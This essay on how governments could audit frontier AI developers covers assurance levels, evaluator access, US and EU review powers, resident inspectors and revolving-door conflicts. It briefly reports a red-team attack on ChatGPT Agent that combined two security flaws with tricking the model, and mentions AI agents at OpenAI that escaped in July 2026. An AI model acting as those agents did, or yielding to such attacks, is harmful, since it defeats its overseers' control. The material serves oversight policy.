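Only AAL-1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 needs reliable ways to prove what a company's chips have been doing, which nobody has yet built at the scale required.

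The recommended minimum for all frontier AI is AAL-1, and the recommended next goal for the leading companies is AAL-2. Even AAL-2 would not reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP resembled the lowest level, because the auditors largely believed the documents the company gave them.

The $1 million cost of AAL-2 also looks low. At $350,000 a year per technical employee, it pays for fewer than three people for a year, while the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had 20. An audit at that price can examine only a sample of a company's practices.

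### The access evaluators have had

Public evaluators have had better access than most outsiders, who can usually only query a model as any customer would. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with the British and American institutes, saying it had given UK AISI model versions without some of the safeguards, unreleased prototypes of its protections, and the written reasoning of a model that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reported similar arrangements that month, with model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected.

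CAISI, the American centre, got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It found two security flaws and built an attack that combined them with a way of tricking the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The companies wrote these accounts, and they concern safeguards on products rather than how the companies train models or use them internally.

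Neither developers nor evaluators regularly publish how many days a test lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Google confirmed to Time magazine that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing it to the public in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, which the company denied.

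Developers sometimes control publication as well. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Britain has published general memoranda with several developers, but these don't specify who may delay or change a test report. In the United States, the government itself stopped publication in 2026.

### The American review window

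The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Fenwick, notes that public release usually comes after these partners get access, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days.

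The window covers only models that the director of the NSA designates based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and gives developers little opportunity to challenge a designation. Developers may also learn little from the test results, since officials will share them only "as appropriate".

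Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his executive order on AI cyber threats on 21 May. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump postponed it after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The final order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Thirty days is enough for a limited review of one model, but AAL-2 takes months. By the time the 30 days begin, the company may have announced a release date, and its employees may have been using the model for months. An evaluator should therefore examine early versions during training and review the company's records throughout the year. It can use the last 30 days to check whether the final model behaves like the versions it has already studied.

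Compulsory review would do little if developers could release a model whenever the evaluator ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI. The agency couldn't block a release, and the developer could proceed if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if the agency had enough staff and tools.

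### Powers in Europe and in the FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, if the developer's documents and answers aren't enough or if the office is investigating a serious risk. It can also appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

These powers don't give the office a fixed period for testing before release. The articles on general-purpose models also don't mention interviews or visits to a developer's offices, both of which the Commission can use when it investigates large online platforms.

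The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would open more of a company to inspection, but mostly by private verifiers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems, including those for models that only employees use. The Commerce Department and the developer would receive the verifier's reports at the same time.

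The department could also ask for the supporting material and order an extra assessment to check a finding. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. But the bill doesn't give the department itself the right to test a model or interview staff, so in an emergency it would depend heavily on a firm that the developer had chosen and paid.

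Refusing access could cost a developer $1 million a day. A 30-day refusal would then cost at most $30 million, which is less than the $40 million shortcut in the earlier example.

Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation notes that the auditor would need only basic competence, not a licence. The developer could bar the auditor from taking notes.

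Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the bill tracker LegiScan. Supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Can the developer refuse? | Time before release | Internal use and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | UK AISI or its American counterpart | Yes | Negotiated | Only what the developer offers |
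| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Yes | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not included |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and its experts | Only at the risk of a fine | None guaranteed | Documents, but no explicit power to interview |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Private verifiers, who report to the government | Only at the risk of a fine | None guaranteed | Included for the largest developers |

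A good law would give the public evaluator both the direct access to models that Europe's AI Office has and the access to staff and internal records that the American FRONTIER Act gives verifiers.

### How voluntary access softens findings

A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it. Suppose an evaluator tests four of a company's models a year and believes a harsh report would create a 25 percent chance of losing access for two years. Publishing the report would then mean losing two future tests on average. Even officials who care only about public safety might soften the summary to keep those tests. If they reason this way each time, they will never publish a harsh report.

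Stock market analysts face similar pressure because they want information from the companies they rate. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) found that managers were more likely to take questions from analysts who had recommended their shares. Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators soften their reports to get information from developers.

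Developers still work with UK AISI even though it keeps finding serious gaps in their models, which Beaumont attributes to the rigour of its tests. This is some evidence that an evaluator can find such gaps without losing developers' cooperation, but outsiders can't see what the institute decided not to publish. The institute also shares data and writes joint papers with Google DeepMind under a research partnership. Its staff may learn things they couldn't demand, but they may also find it harder to criticise their co-authors.

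An evaluator without legal powers can offer every developer the same published terms before testing begins. The developer could have five working days to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the evaluator would decide the final wording. The people who negotiate access shouldn't write the findings. Each report should state which versions the evaluator received and when, and what the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors already do.

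### Inspectors who work on site

An inspector who works at a company every day needs to ask for access less often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each plant. They watch repairs and safety tests, attend meetings, and read fault reports. They can also call in specialists from a regional office.

The plant must give inspectors a free office and "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of its own employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

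Bank regulators also keep examiners inside the largest American banks. The best evidence that being nearby helps comes from regulators' local offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a regulator closed its nearest field office, banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail, compared with similar banks in the same area.

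*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) found that Italian banks reported more bad loans after an on-site inspection, which suggests that they had been hiding some. Both studies are good evidence that examiners learn more up close, but neither tests the effect of stationing them inside a bank permanently.

Examiners on site can still be in the wrong department. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none in that office.

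They can also miss the importance of what they see. Resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general found that in 2000 its staff received a company report on the leaking acid but did not recognise how serious it was. At Wells Fargo, examiners knew by early 2010 of about 700 employee complaints about abuse of the bank's sales incentives. Regulators did not fine the bank for opening accounts without customers' permission until 2016.

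Some of these failures may come from familiarity. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its examiners too deferential to banks. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied thousands of factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Part of that drop could be real improvement, but the result supports limits on how long an inspector stays with one company.

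### What residents at an AI developer could see

Placing three resident inspectors at each of six developers would require 18 people. At $350,000 each, they would cost $6.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of the American centre's appropriation but less than a tenth of UK AISI's budget.

Resident inspectors could attend the meetings where managers decide on a release and learn whether the safety team objected. They could check that customers receive the same model an evaluator tested, keep a list of the models employees use, and hear about incidents on the day they happen. In July 2026, a resident inspector at OpenAI might have told the government about the escaped agents before Hugging Face or the public knew, but probably couldn't have stopped the agents. Employees who thought a manager was hiding a problem would also have someone nearby to talk to.

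But an on-site desk is less useful to a resident inspector at an AI company than at a reactor, where the inspector can watch a worker close a valve. Most of what matters at a developer happens on computers, often in data centres hundreds of miles away, and AI agents work through the night. Resident inspectors would need accounts that let them search logs, computing records and incident reports at any time, without managers seeing their searches.

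Even with such accounts, three people couldn't follow thousands of employees, read private messages or find a training run the company had left out of its records. They also couldn't tell whether a model is dangerous by looking at the numbers inside it. They would notice things that need investigation, and specialists at headquarters would do most of the testing.

Seven years would be too long for one posting, since Anthropic hasn't existed that long. Two or three years would give residents time to learn the company's systems, and the evaluator could replace one of the three residents each year so that two always have experience there. Residents should report what they find, and officials who don't work alongside the company's staff should decide what to do about it.

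### Officials who later join the industry

Residents and testers may hope for a job at the company they are checking. Researchers have found that people in this position may try to earn one either by being lenient or by showing how good they are at finding faults.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners, many of whom later join law firms that file patent applications. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to others, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. The leniency was strongest in years when the firms were hiring, and it led the office to grant weaker patents. Examiners in the same specialty receive similar applications and mostly don't choose them, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference.

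Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired officials as a reward for leniency, we would expect the opposite. The researchers think people who understand regulation become more valuable when it is strict and complicated. Officials would then have little reason to go easy on banks, but they might gain from making the rules needlessly complicated.

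The patent study is better evidence about individual decisions. The banking study compares flows of workers with overall enforcement, so it can't show whether a particular examiner did a favour for a future employer. *Inconsistent Regulators*, the earlier study of federal and state bank examiners, also found no support for career motives.

Other professions show the same split. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had on average enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues. But *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them.

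The difference may come from what the future employer gains. A patent examiner or credit analyst can favour a particular firm through a judgement that few outsiders will check. A government lawyer argues against capable opponents in court, and a law firm looking for a litigator would rather hire one who wins. This explanation fits all four studies, but four are too few to prove it.

AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Developers hire people who can break their safeguards, so a red-team member who wants such a job has good reason to find as many faults as possible. An official who decides whether a safeguard is good enough or whether to publish a fault is closer to the patent examiner. The evaluator should be most careful about who makes those decisions.

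### Rules for staff

The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff treat the job as a "tour of duty". They are likely to return to the industry, where pay can be many times higher. If leniency raised an official's chance of getting a job paying £1 million a year by 10 percentage points, that leniency would be worth £100,000 a year on average, more than two-thirds of the institute's top ordinary salary. Higher public pay would help with recruitment but couldn't remove an incentive of that size.

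The evaluator can instead make it harder for staff to trade leniency for a job at a developer. At least two people should make each important decision, and they shouldn't all come from the same developer. Anyone who starts talking to a company about a job should immediately stop working on its models. American federal employees already follow a similar rule.

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before joining a company they have judged. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. In a field with six large employers, a ban on joining any of them would discourage many good candidates from taking the public job. The evaluator could instead assign each reviewer to two or three developers and apply the ban only to those.

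It could also pay people while they wait. If ten staff a year left for such companies, paying each of them for six months at £145,000 a year would cost £725,000, or about 1 percent of UK AISI's budget.

Any rule restricting inspectors' moves to industry should depend on what they worked on, not their salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) studied a US restriction on such moves that applies only above a pay cutoff in *Closing the Revolving Door*. In agencies with broad powers over well-paying industries, about a third of regulators kept their pay just below the cutoff, giving up about 5 percent of what they could have earned.

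Shares are a more immediate conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026, so even a small early stake could be worth far more than a lifetime of public pay. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called selling his shares "expensive". Disclosing shares is not enough for people who make decisions about the company. Shareholders also have a reason to be harsh on its rivals, so they should not make decisions about those companies either.

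Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They recognise that former employees can't always sell shares in a private company quickly. These people could still advise on a narrow technical subject while somebody else leads the review. The same arrangement suits people who have recently left a developer.

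Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a few months, need stricter limits when the employer is a developer. Someone who expects to return to OpenAI has a stronger conflict of interest than a patent examiner who only hopes to be hired by a firm whose applications they review. The evaluator should pay its temporary staff itself and borrow them from universities, national laboratories and the intelligence agencies, which already supply some of UK AISI's people. A developer's engineers can explain their systems as witnesses without joining the team that evaluates those systems.

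When someone leaves to work for a developer, a colleague should reread the decisions that person made about the company in the previous year. With ten departures a year and two days for each, this would take one person about four weeks a year.
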